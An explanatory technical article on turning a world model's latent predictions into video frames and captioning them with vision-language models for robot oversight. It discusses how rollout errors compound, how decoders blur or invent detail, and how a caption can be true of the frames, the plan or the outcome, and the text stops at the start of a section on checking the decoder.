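# Captioning a World Model's Decoded Predictions with Vision-Language Models

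## What the method is and where it is used

Some robots and game-playing programs choose actions using a world model, a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop given a sequence of actions. Many world models make these predictions in an internal numerical code that people cannot read. One way to make the predictions understandable is to decode them into video frames and give the frames to a vision-language model (VLM), a model that takes images or video and text as input and produces text. The VLM then describes the predicted events in a sentence or two.

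Suppose a robot arm is about to pick up a cup. Before the arm moves, its world model takes the current camera image and the proposed motor commands and predicts the next few seconds. A second network turns the prediction into a short clip. A VLM, prompted to describe what happens in the clip, writes "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle". Someone who knows that the handle is cracked can now stop the arm. The description may be wrong, though, because the VLM received only the predicted clip and had no access to the cup or the motor commands.

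### The chain from image to sentence

A latent state is the vector of numbers in which a world model encodes a situation. *Grounded World Model* (2026) describes a latent world model for robot control as two parts: an observation model, which encodes what the robot observes into a latent state, and a transition model, which predicts the latent consequence of a candidate sequence of actions. Adding a decoder and a VLM gives the whole chain:

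$$z_t = E(x_t)$$
$$\hat z_{t+1:t+H} = F(z_t,\ a_{t:t+H-1})$$
$$\hat x_{t+1:t+H} = D(\hat z_{t+1:t+H})$$
$$y = C(\hat x_{t+1:t+H},\ q)$$

Here $x_t$ is the observation at time $t$, usually one or more camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. The encoder $E$ turns it into the latent state $z_t$. The transition model $F$ predicts the latent states that follow from $z_t$ and the next $H$ actions. The decoder $D$ turns a latent state into an image. The VLM $C$ produces the text $y$ from the decoded frames and a prompt $q$. *DREAMSTEER* (Cui, Arnaud and colleagues, 2026) presents the first three steps in almost this form for a robot system built at Meta.

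Hats mark predictions, so only $x_t$ comes from a camera. An imagined rollout is a sequence of latent states or frames that the world model predicts without new observations. A latent plan pairs the candidate or chosen actions, $a$, with the latent states the model predicts they will lead to, $\hat z$. A VLM acts as a captioner when it describes frames in words, and as a judge when it scores frames or decides whether a task succeeded. Much of the published work uses a judge, but the three steps before the VLM are the same.

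The text depends on the latent plan only through the decoded frames, so no captioner can distinguish two latent plans that decode to identical frames.

Engineers accept an unreadable code partly because predicting in it takes little computation. On the same graphics card, a ten-step prediction took 0.59 seconds with Cui and colleagues' latent model and 23.12 seconds with a video diffusion model.

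### Why anyone wants the text

The simplest reason to caption a world model's predictions is to know what a machine will do before it does it. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) give the examples of a hospital robot about to hand a patient a dose of medicine and a household robot that has to "clean the room" and will throw away some of the owner's possessions. They also point out that naming the action is not enough. If a robot reports only that it will wipe the table, people still don't know whether it predicts there will be objects on the table or what it would do with them. The predicted states should contain that information.

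Some evidence suggests that ordinary users benefit from seeing such predictions. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) asked 70 people to work out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee by a fictional recipe. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots of the attempt. Beside each snapshot, one group also saw an image, generated by a modified world model, of what the surroundings should have looked like for the agent to choose the right action. That group understood the agent significantly better. However, the images had no captions, the setting was a small two-dimensional game, and the experimenters had deliberately overfitted the agent to one layout. The study supports showing people decoded predictions, but it did not test whether adding captions helps.

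Captions are more useful when there are many predictions to compare. A robot policy (the part of an agent that maps what it observes to an action) can often propose several movements from the same position, such as picking up a cup by the handle or with a finger inside the rim. The difference matters if the cup is for a guest. A short description of each candidate lets a person or another language model check it against a preference that nobody programmed in.

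The same look-ahead can serve as a safety check. World-action models, a recent family of robot models, generate future frames and robot actions together. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mainstream ones execute every short batch of commands without checking it. Its own system first predicts the outcome of each batch, and a small trained network then turns the predicted frames, the current views and the commands into a risk score, with no text. In simulation, this cut the share of trials with a hazardous event from 27.0% to 10.8%. On a set of 300 test questions, the system scored 94.2%, against 72.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 63.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without special training. These two general-purpose VLMs were given the current views and the raw commands but not the predicted frames, so the comparison does not measure how well a captioner would spot danger in those frames.

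### Why go through pictures

Barker and Leonetti's system, Somniloquy, translates latent states directly into language. Training such a translator requires sequences of latent states paired with sentences that describe them, and someone has to create these pairs. Barker and Leonetti wrote a rule-based narrator for each of their simulated environments. The narrator composes each sentence from the true positions of the robot and objects, which cannot be read off directly in a real kitchen. In *From Foresight to Forethought*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) annotated robot recordings by hand to train their own latent-to-text route. Their FOREWARN system also provides the closest published test of the captioning chain.

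Decoding the predictions into images avoids this work. Many world models already have a decoder, because they learned their code by reconstructing images from it. The VLM can be used off the shelf, since it has already learned about cups and handles from other data. Cui and colleagues combined a policy, a world model and a VLM-based critic in this way, without training any of them on data from the laboratory where they ran the tests. *RxBrain* (2026) observes that world-action models do not naturally support inspecting an imagined scene through language.

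Some world models come without a decoder, but one can be trained afterwards without captions, because each recorded image has a matching latent state. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) trained a plain decoder this way on a finished model with frozen weights. *Grounded World Model* avoids both decoder and captions by making its predictions in the representation space of a model that already relates video to language. A program can then rank plans by how close their predicted futures are to an instruction, but this doesn't tell a reader what else would happen.

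### Planners, trained policies and simulators

The chain occurs in three kinds of system, and "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle" is about something different in each.

A planner proposes several action sequences, imagines the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and carries out the sequence with the best score. At each decision, the planner DREAMSTEER takes five samples from a pretrained policy and adds eight fixed motions such as "move left" or "close the gripper". It decodes the thirteen imagined rollouts, and its critic estimates how much progress each makes towards the instruction. Imagining and scoring takes about one second per candidate. A caption here describes one of the thirteen candidates, and only the winner is carried out, so the other twelve predictions are never tested. World-action models can also be used for planning, by sampling several pairs of future and action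 and selecting among them. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study this procedure in *Beyond Visual Quality*. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also lists synthetic training data and evaluation as uses for these models' predictions. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) treats each imagined future as a hypothesis about what an action will do, with physical consequences if the hypothesis is unreliable.

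The Dreamer agents use their world model mainly during training. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, whose latent state combines a running memory $h_t$ with a code $z_t$ for the current moment. An actor network learns to choose actions and a critic network learns to judge them, both from imagined trajectories of 16 steps. When the agent acts in its environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning". *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls training on imagined trajectories background planning. It contrasts this with Dreamer's predecessor PlaNet, which used model-predictive control to search over imagined futures when it acted.

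A Dreamer robot reaching for the cup does not produce a rollout that could be captioned. An observer has to generate one by running the actor and the world model together from the current latent state, with the actor supplying each action and the world model supplying the next state. Barker and Leonetti translate rollouts of this kind. The observer also has to decode the frames. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), on the second version of Dreamer, explains that the agent predicts no images while it learns its behaviour, which lets it simulate 2,500 latent trajectories at once on a single graphics processor. A caption of a decoded rollout forecasts what the policy would do if the world model is right, but the agent does not use this forecast when it acts.

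In a simulator, the world model and the policy are separate systems, often from different developers. The policy receives a generated frame and picks an action, the world model generates the next frame from that action, and the loop repeats. Developers use this to test policies without wearing out robots. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight robot policies in such a loop for 30 seconds at a time and had GPT-4o score the videos from 0 to 5. The scores correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard from real robots. Eight policies is a small sample, however. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey that lists several systems of this type, warns that agreement depends on which policies are tested. A simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that encounters new situations.

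Simulators have also exposed dangerous behaviour. For *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a team at Google DeepMind edited hazards into camera images and let a policy act in the generated video. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and shut the lid on a pair of scissors when told to close a laptop. The team saw the same behaviour when it rebuilt both scenes with real props. People scored the generated videos, and the team lists scoring by VLMs as future work.

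An artefact is something visible in generated frames that comes from the world model's errors, such as an object melting or vanishing. If the cup disappears halfway to the shelf in a simulator, a judge that only answers "success" or "failure" will mark the policy down for the world model's error. Jeon and colleagues give partial scores for this reason. A vanishing cup is also physically implausible, meaning that it breaks ordinary physics, as would a finger passing through the cup's wall. Other artefacts are physically plausible, such as a cup drawn ten centimetres too far to the left.

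### True of the frames, of the plan, of the world

A caption such as "The gripper lifts the cup by the handle" can be true or false of three things: the decoded images, the planned latent states behind them, and what happens when the robot carries out the actions.

If the latent states encode a grip on the rim but the decoder draws the fingers slightly too low, at the handle, the captioner will describe the frames correctly but misreport the plan. Something similar may have happened in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, where decoded rollouts of a lifting task showed an irrelevant block in the wrong place. The paper attributes this to the decoder hallucinating, but only as a belief, and the images alone could not show whether it is correct.

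Even when the decoder works perfectly, a caption can be wrong about the world. Suppose the latent states and the frames both show a firm grip on a cup's handle, but when the robot reaches out, the cup slips because the handle is greasy. The caption matches the frames and the plan, but not what happens. Barker and Leonetti run into this problem when they test their translator by comparing each translation with what happens on execution. When the two disagree, they cannot tell whether the translation or the world model was wrong.

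A caption can also match the real outcome by luck, when the world model and the captioner both make mistakes. For example, the world model's decoded frames might show a gripper holding a cup by the rim, while the captioner writes "handle" because people usually lift cups that way. If the real gripper then takes the handle, the caption will count as a success when it is checked only against the outcome.

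Some of these standards are easier to apply than others. Checking a caption against the frames only requires looking at them, provided they show the answer. If the gripper hides the handle, the frames make the caption neither true nor false. Yuan and colleagues draw a related distinction between an outcome that the prediction obscures and one that the evaluator overlooks, and report that telling the two apart remains an open problem. Checking against the world requires carrying out the actions, which defeats the purpose if the aim was to prevent them, although in a conventional simulator an experimenter can restore the same starting state and try every candidate in turn. The plan is the hardest to check because nobody can read the latent states directly. Testing a caption against them requires a second way of interpreting them, which has errors of its own.

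## How an imagined future is computed, and how it drifts from reality

A world model predicts the future one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Small errors can therefore grow into large ones before a decoder or captioner runs. How fast they grow depends on how the model computes each step and on what kind of input it received during training.

### One step, with and without an image

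The Dreamer agents use a recurrent state-space model, a design that *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced for the planner PlaNet. Hafner and colleagues compute the memory $h_t$ and the current code $z_t$ as follows:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\ z_{t-1},\ a_{t-1})$$
$$z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t,\ x_t)$$
$$\hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

The first line updates the memory from the previous memory, code and action, without randomness. The other two lines are alternative ways to obtain the code, and the symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws it from a probability distribution. When a camera image $x_t$ is available, the encoder $q$ computes this distribution from the image and the memory. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) calls it the posterior. When there is no image, a second network $p$ computes a distribution from the memory alone, called the prior.

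Suppose a robot has just closed its gripper on the handle of a cup. The memory reflects the approach and the command to close, but not the result. The prior might give a probability of 0.9 to codes in which the gripper holds the cup and 0.1 to codes in which the cup has slipped. Once the next image arrives, the posterior can determine which happened.

While the robot operates, every new image corrects the code in this way. An imagined rollout has no new images, so it uses only priors:

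$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t,\ z_t,\ a_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid h_{t+1})$$
$$\hat h_{t+2} = f(h_{t+1},\ \hat z_{t+1},\ a_{t+1}), \qquad \hat z_{t+2} \sim p(\cdot \mid \hat h_{t+2})$$

The first line starts from an observed code. From the second line on, the model builds its memory from its own predicted codes. In one demonstration, Hafner and colleagues gave the model five images and a full sequence of actions, and it predicted the next 45 frames without further images.

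Training makes the prior useful by moving it closer to the posterior. At each step of a recorded episode, the model computes both distributions, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. One loss term adjusts the prior to match the posterior. A second, with a tenth of the weight, adjusts the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict. Making the codes too easy to predict would strip them of information, because a code that carries no information is trivial to predict. Hafner and colleagues therefore switch off both terms once the divergence falls below a threshold.

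### Predicting video directly

Many video world models have no separate memory and predict each frame from the frames before it. Jeon and colleagues write the probability of a whole video as a product of such steps:

$$p(x_{1:N} \mid x_0,\ a_{1:N}) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1},\ a_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is a real image and $a_i$ is the action that leads to frame $i$. To generate a video, the model predicts $\hat x_1$ from $x_0$, then $\hat x_2$ from $x_0$ and $\hat x_1$, and so on. Some models instead generate several frames at once. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that generates chunks of eight frames from the planned actions, a fixed reference image and the four latest frames. After each chunk, the last four generated frames replace the previous four in the input.

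### Why errors grow

During training, a video world model usually predicts each frame from the true preceding frames, a method called teacher forcing. In use, it has to predict from frames it generated itself. If it draws a cup slightly too far left in one frame, the next prediction starts from the misplaced cup.

A simple bound shows the effect. Let $e_k$ be the error after $k$ predicted steps, $\varepsilon$ the most that a single step can add, and $L$ the factor by which a step multiplies the error it receives. Starting from an exact state,

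$$e_{k+1} \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon, \qquad e_H \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}).$$

If each step adds at most one millimetre of new error, the bound after 16 steps is 16 millimetres for $L = 1$ and about 36 millimetres for $L = 1.1$. For $L$ below 1, the total error stays bounded however long the rollout is. This can happen when a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because it ends up in the same place wherever it started. In practice, $\varepsilon$ may also rise, because the model was never trained on frames containing its own mistakes.

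Recurrent state-space models have the same mismatch because their memory is built from posteriors during training but from priors during a rollout. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions an optional remedy called latent overshooting, an extra training term that enforces consistency over several predicted steps.

Jeon and colleagues measured the drift on BAIR Robot Pushing, a collection of short, low-resolution clips of a robot arm. They trained small video models on 15-frame windows. For each of 64 test clips, each model received one real frame and the recorded actions, then generated 29 frames. The researchers compared the generated frames with the recorded ones using structural similarity (SSIM), which equals 1 when two images are identical.

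| What the model predicts from during training | SSIM, frames 1–14 | SSIM, frames 15–29 |
|---|---|---|
| True frames (teacher forcing) | 0.794 | 0.712 |
| Its own generated frames (Self Forcing) | 0.793 | 0.695 |
| A mixture (Step Forcing, the team's method) | 0.806 | 0.737 |
| Step Forcing without the recorded frames | 0.600 | 0.375 |

With teacher forcing, similarity fell from 0.794 within the length of the training window to 0.712 beyond it. Training on the model's own output did not raise the score beyond the window. Jeon and colleagues report that this kind of training keeps the video plausible but weakens its response to the actions. For example, a recorded command may move the gripper two centimetres to the right when the model's own frames have put the gripper one centimetre too far left. If the recorded next frame is still the target, the model learns to produce three centimetres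 of movement from a two-centimetre command. After many such examples, the link between command and movement becomes unreliable.

Step Forcing avoids most of this by mixing in recorded frames, with noise added, about half the time. When the team removed these frames, the SSIM score fell sharply. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because SSIM also falls when a frame is blurred or an object is out of place, and the comparison didn't directly measure how well the video followed the actions. If the explanation is right, it is a serious problem for captions. A smooth clip that follows the wrong actions leads the captioner to describe the outcome of a different plan, without an obvious error, such as a melting cup, to reveal the mistake.

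*PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) measures how long a rollout stays believable on real two-armed robot tasks. Three people marked the first obvious error in each generated video, such as a vanishing object, a jump in the arm's motion or an object resting on nothing. Ctrl-World, an existing video world model, completed an average of 41.5% of a rollout before the first such error, compared with 70.1% for the team's own model. For stacking blocks, even the better model reached only 43.0%. Ma and colleagues explain that small position errors quickly amplify in stacking, which corresponds to a large $L$. The measure covers only visible errors, so a rollout that looks normal but puts the cup in the wrong place would count as error-free.

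### Completed tasks after failed grasps

World models can also predict success when the robot's action fails. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe predicted videos in which an object rises with the gripper even though the gripper missed it. They attribute this to the training data. Most robot recordings are successful demonstrations, so the object nearly always rises after the gripper closes.

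To measure how imagined futures drift from reality, the DreamTrue team ran four robot policies in a physics simulator on three tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other. The runs produced 240 action trajectories, of which 96 completed the task and 144 failed. Two world models, Ctrl-World and the team's own DreamTrue, received the opening images and full trajectory of each attempt and generated a video of it. People who did not know which model had made a video judged whether it showed the task succeeding. Ctrl-World's videos showed a completed task for 26 of the 144 failed attempts, and DreamTrue's did for 12.

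The researchers also compared success rates in the videos with those in the simulator, separately for each combination of policy, task and difficulty. The average error was 12.9 percentage points with Ctrl-World and 7.1 with DreamTrue. DreamTrue was trained partly on other recordings from the same simulator, which may have lowered its error.

Li and colleagues trained DreamTrue in two stages. After ordinary training on recordings, the generated arm followed its commands closely, but when the team altered the recorded movements, 48.12% of the resulting videos contained an implausible interaction between robot and object. In the second stage, the team generated many videos of altered movements and penalised visible defects, which were identified by a VLM trained on human labels. The rate fell to 6.25%, while the arm followed its commands about as well as before. A correctly moving arm is therefore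 weak evidence that the objects around it move correctly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that when something blocks the camera's view, their method may still reward a physically wrong interaction that looks right.

World models can also err towards failure. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Ctrl-World showed the cube-sorting task succeeding in 11.5% of rollouts, while the real robot succeeded in 83.3%. The policy in those tests chose its next movements from the generated frames, so a corrupted frame could make it choose the wrong ones, whereas Li and colleagues replayed fixed actions. The two studies differ in other ways too, so this may be only part of the explanation.

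### One future or many

A world model predicts a probability distribution over futures, and a rollout is one draw from it. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) designed the model in *World Models* this way because many environments are partly random. Their network outputs a mixture of bell curves for the next code, and a temperature setting controls how random each draw is.

An observer who wants a single rollout can take the most likely code at every step, but this can hide an outcome that has more than a 50% chance under the model. Suppose the model gives a cup a 5% chance of slipping at each of 16 steps. "No slip" is the most likely result every time, so the rollout shows the cup arriving safely on the shelf. But the chance that it never slips is only $0.95^{16}$, or about 44%.

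Sampling many rollouts at random reveals outcomes that a single rollout can miss, although rare ones take many samples. If one future in ten contains a slip, ten rollouts will miss it 35% of the time and thirty will miss it 4% of the time. Each rollout then needs its own caption, and the reader also needs the count, for example "the cup slips in 3 of 30 rollouts".

Agreement among the rollouts doesn't show that they are right. A model trained on few missed grasps may show a successful lift in every rollout, because they all come from the same faulty distribution. Disagreement can also mislead. Dreamer's actor picks its actions at random too, so two rollouts may differ simply because the robot did something else. Holding the actions fixed rules this out. Some variation would remain even in a fully predictable world, because Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into the predictions,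 which gives every value of the code a small probability in every situation.

### Policies that exploit the world model

A policy that learns inside a world model can come to rely on the model's mistakes. The best-known early case is an agent that Ha and Schmidhuber trained on VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom. The agent has to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved when the average score is above 750.

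Ha and Schmidhuber first trained a world model on recordings of the game. They then trained the controller, which picks actions, entirely inside the world model's predictions. They used an evolution strategy, which tries many variants of the controller and builds on those that score highest, including any that rely on tricks that work only in the model. If the model failed to predict fireballs in one corner, for instance, variants that went to that corner would survive longest. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts Ha and Schmidhuber's warning that an agent can easily find a policy that does well in the model but fails in the real game. This usually happens because the policy reaches situations unlike the model's training data.

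They addressed this by raising the temperature, which added randomness that made the imagined game harder and the model's flaws harder to exploit. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the work, reports that an agent trained this way survived an average of 1,092 time steps in the actual game, longer than in the imagined one.

When a planner compares thirteen imagined rollouts and picks the best, an error that makes a rollout look better also makes it more likely to be picked. So even if the world model's errors are neutral on average, the chosen rollout will tend to look better than what would really happen, and its caption will tend to be too favourable as well.

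### Scoring how reliable a prediction is

Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to estimate which parts of a rollout are unreliable. The network gives each eight-frame chunk a hallucination score between 0 and 1. Its inputs are the generated frames, the actions, the current observation and the first image of the rollout.

To create training targets, the team had the world model predict chunks for recorded action sequences, from both successful and failed attempts, and compared them with what the camera had recorded. Three measures, $q_1$ to $q_3$, capture agreement in visual content, depth and movement. A fourth, $q_4$, rates the image quality of the generated frames. With each measure rescaled to run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the target score is

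$$s = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_4).$$

The network needs recorded futures only for training, so it can also score the imagined results of actions that nobody has carried out.

Chen and colleagues tested the network on 50 chunks from a robot simulator, 18 of which people had labelled as hallucinated. Given a random hallucinated chunk and a random sound one, the network ranks the hallucinated one as worse 94% of the time. Image quality alone does so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, because the hallucinated chunks in this small sample tended to look better. This casts some doubt on the training target, since a quarter of it comes from image quality.

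The team then used the score to train robot policies inside the world model, multiplying each reward by $1 - \alpha s$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Across three groups of simulated tasks, the policies succeeded 63.7% of the time on average, compared with 60.9% without the score. In one group, success fell from 64.0% to 61.6%, although a stronger penalty raised it to 66.2%. On a physical robot, the policies succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for the closest competing method, a difference too small to be strong evidence of an advantage.

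Developers could show such a score beside a caption as a warning, though it would not identify which part of the caption to doubt. Chen and colleagues did not test this use.

### Wrong about the world, right about the plan

A high hallucination score suggests that the generated frames differ from what would really happen, but the frames may still represent the agent's plan correctly. For example, if PlaNet's world model predicts that a gripper will lift a cup when it will actually miss the handle, the planner may choose the movement because of that prediction. The caption "the gripper lifts the cup" would then describe the plan correctly and explain the planner's choice, although it would be wrong about the outcome. A captioner that wrote "the gripper misses the cup" would forecast the outcome correctly but hide the reason for the movement.

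A caption can explain a planner's choice only if it describes the rollouts that the planner scored. The system has to store those rollouts because they are random draws, and a second rollout of the same actions can turn out differently.

A Dreamer policy acts without consulting a rollout, so its actions are less closely tied to one. Errors in the imagined trajectories it trained on still shape its behaviour, and a rollout that an observer generates afterwards may contain the same errors. When the world model is only a simulator for testing someone else's policy, its errors can change what the policy does next, but they aren't part of the policy's plan.

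## How latent states become frames

A decoder turns each latent state into an image. Even if the world model predicts the future perfectly, the decoder can leave out details that the latent state encodes, such as the handle of a cup, or add details that the latent state does not determine, such as which way the handle points. How likely each error is depends largely on the decoder's training.

### What reconstruction training rewards

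Most decoders learn by reconstruction. An encoder turns a recorded image into a latent state, the decoder turns the latent state back into an image, and training adjusts the decoder to make the two images more alike. A common measure of the difference is the mean squared error over the image's $N$ pixel values:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2$$

The squared-error loss weights every pixel equally. Suppose the handle of a cup covers 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a 64 by 64 frame, or 0.39%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the handle differs from the table behind it by 0.5, a decoder that erases the handle adds only $0.0039 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.001$ to the loss. Shifting the brightness of the whole frame by 3% of the scale adds about as much. But if the plan is to lift the cup by its handle, those 16 pixels matter far more for the caption than the right brightness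 does.

Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) argue in *R2-Dreamer* that large, irrelevant areas such as the background dominate a world model's training signal, so the model spends its capacity on them and may ignore small objects that matter. They built a version of Dreamer without a decoder and tested it on simulated control tasks with shrunken objects, such as one where an arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size. It did substantially better than its competitors on these tasks and about as well on ordinary ones. The experiment measured how well the agents acted, not the images their decoders produced.

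*MuDreamer* (2024) reports a similar weakness. When unrelated real-world videos replaced the background of a control task, the third version of Dreamer concentrated on details of the videos. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) proposes filtering irrelevant content out of the images the decoder must reproduce. This may help the agent, but it is risky for captioning. If the filter treats a person's hand as irrelevant, the hand will be missing from the decoded frames and the captioner cannot mention it.

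### Decoders trained together with the latent states

Dreamer's encoder, memory and decoder all learn from the same loss. In the notation of the previous section, its image term is

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t),$$

which is small when the decoder assigns a high probability to the true image. If the decoder outputs a bell curve of fixed width around each pixel value, minimising this term is the same as minimising the squared error. Other terms train the model to predict rewards, to predict whether the episode continues, and to keep the prior close to the posterior.

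Because the image loss also shapes the latent states, they fit the decoder well, but they may omit details that contribute little to that loss. The reward term can counteract this. If the robot earns a reward only for lifting the cup by the handle, the latent state may encode the handle even though the decoder does not draw it. A handle missing from the picture may therefore still be present in the latent state.

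Other information is lost because a camera image cannot show it. A gripper squeezing a cup with 20 newtons may look the same as one squeezing with 5. Contact is hard to see when one pixel covers a centimetre of the table, since a two-millimetre gap between finger and handle is then a fifth of a pixel. If a cereal box hides the cup, Dreamer's memory $h_t$ may still encode the cup's position, but the decoder learned to match camera images, so it should draw only the box. These limits apply to any decoder that outputs ordinary images.

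A Dreamer decoder trained with squared error adds little sharp detail, although it can give an object its usual colour or shape when the latent state doesn't specify them. Wu and colleagues trained a Dreamer world model for a real robot, with latent states that had to support image decoding. They report that their VLM still could not recognise fine-grained outcomes in the reconstructed images. This result alone doesn't show whether the decoder removed the details or the VLM failed to detect them.

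### Decoders fitted to an existing code

Many newer world models use a latent representation that was not trained to reconstruct images. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) starts from DINOv2, a network that turns an image into a grid of general-purpose feature vectors, one for each patch. It keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains a transition model to predict the next grid. To visualise the predictions, it trains a separate decoder to minimise the squared error between recorded images and their reconstructions.

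This decoder has no effect on the robot's behaviour, because the planner compares the predicted features with the features of a goal image without computing a picture. When Zhou and colleagues also used the decoder's loss to train the transition model, performance got worse. A developer who wants readable predictions therefore has a reason to keep the decoder separate.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, that also predicts features. Its developers trained a decoder on recorded robot video with a squared-error loss, then applied it unchanged to the model's predictions. They chose a simple, deterministic network that decodes each frame separately because they wanted a tool for interpreting the model. A decoder that processed a whole clip might smooth over a sudden jump in the predicted states.

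In one test, the developers gave the world model the same arm movements twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded frames, the cup moved with the closed gripper but stayed still when the gripper was open. The frames preserved a difference that matters for a caption, though the paper shows this only as an example.

A decoder of this kind can recover only what the original encoder kept. If the features do not record the colour of a cup, the decoder has to supply one, and a decoder trained in a laboratory full of white cups might draw it white. Decoders can be large enough to learn much about how such places usually look. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (2026), the decoder has 154 million parameters and the next-state predictor has 94 million. *CF-JEPA* (2026) labels its added decoder "Diagnostic Only".

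A developer can also reuse an existing decoder. Cui and colleagues use DINOv2 features with a frozen decoder and train their world model without a pixel loss. This saves work, but the decoder is not adapted to the robot's surroundings, so it may draw an unfamiliar tool as something more common. To test whether the decoded frames were good enough for their purpose, the team gave a VLM-based judge real clips and the corresponding imagined rollouts. The two sets of progress scores correlated at 0.66 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.79). The frames evidently preserved some information about progress, but that correlation combines the errors of prediction, decoding and judging.

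The camera view also matters. Cui and colleagues' world model accepts up to four views, but the judge scored frames from only one. The judge sometimes preferred a worse action, often because the outcomes looked alike from that camera. A second decoded view might have shown the difference.

### Blur and invented detail

When a latent state leaves something open, a decoder trained with squared error draws an average. For a given latent state $z$, the image that minimises the expected squared error is

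$$D(z) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid z],$$

the mean of all images that could go with $z$. Suppose the latent state encodes a cup but leaves ten equally likely positions for its handle, none of them overlapping. Count the loss from erasing the handle as 1. Drawing it boldly in one of the ten positions costs 1.8 on average, because a wrong guess spoils the pixels in two places. The cheapest image costs 0.9 and shows ten handles, each at a tenth of full strength. To a person, this would look like a cup with a faint smear around it.

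A generative decoder is trained to produce realistic images instead. A diffusion decoder, for example, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the latent state. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) describes such a decoder for the codes of image-recognition networks. Given the latent state of the cup, a diffusion decoder would draw one sharp handle, but with different noise it might draw the handle somewhere else. Less detail is lost to blur, but the decoder has filled in the handle's position, and a viewer can't tell from the image that the world model didn't predict it.

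These errors are likely to affect a captioner differently. When the handle is smeared, the captioner may leave it out or guess, but a reader who also looks at the frame can see that something is unclear. A sharp picture shows no sign of uncertainty, so the captioner may write "the gripper lifts the cup by the handle, which points left" even though the latent state did not encode the handle's direction. That caption would describe the frame correctly, but the plan would not support it.

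Blur is a poor measure of the world model's uncertainty. The V-JEPA 2 paper attributes the blurry backgrounds in its images partly to the decoder's limited capacity. A sharp image can also come from an uncertain model. Dreamer samples one latent code before decoding, so a future in which a cup tips over may look clear even if the model gave it a 10% probability.

World models that make a single prediction can have trouble when more than one outcome is possible. DINO-WM, for example, trains its transition model with squared error on features, so when a cup might either stand or fall, the model's best prediction is an average of the two feature grids. That average may not match any real scene. An averaging decoder would probably render it as a blur, while a generative decoder might produce a detailed image of a standing cup, a fallen cup or something else.

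### Drawing predicted states

Developers mostly train decoders on latent states computed from real images, but a rollout contains predicted states. Dreamer's decoder is trained on posterior states, which the encoder has corrected with the current image, but in a rollout it decodes prior states, which are predicted without that image. The V-JEPA 2-AC decoder was also trained only on encoded recordings. A predicted state may therefore be unlike any state the decoder was trained on.

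Research on image generators has examined the same problem in more detail. Many image generators produce a latent code and decode it with a decoder trained on the codes of real photographs. *Efficient Fréchet Distributional Decoder Alignment for Latent Generative Models* (2026) calls the difference between the generated codes and the training codes the decoder train-generation mismatch. According to *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models* (2026), developers can either improve the generator so that its codes more closely resemble real ones, or adapt the decoder to the codes the generator produces.

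*Sample-Aligned Decoders for Latent Generative Models* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. With the original decoder, pictures from one generator were more saturated than real photographs and had about twice as many pixels clipped to white or black. The team trained the decoder further so that its pictures of generated codes would resemble real photographs overall, while its pictures of real codes stayed nearly the same. This brought the colours close to those of real photographs. It did not repair objects with the wrong structure and, according to the paper, cannot do so.

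Adapting the decoder to remove strange colours could harm captioning, because those colours may be a sign to the reader that the latent state is unusual. If the adapted decoder removes them but still produces a misshapen gripper, the frame looks more trustworthy without being more accurate. Nobody has tested this on world models, and cleaner frames might equally help a captioner recognise the objects.

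Training the decoder directly on predicted states, with the recorded future images as targets, can teach it to compensate for the world model's errors. If the world model regularly predicts that a cup will end up two centimetres too far left, the decoder can reduce its loss by drawing the cup two centimetres further right. The frames would then match the real outcome more closely but no longer show what the world model predicted.

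### Checking the decoder

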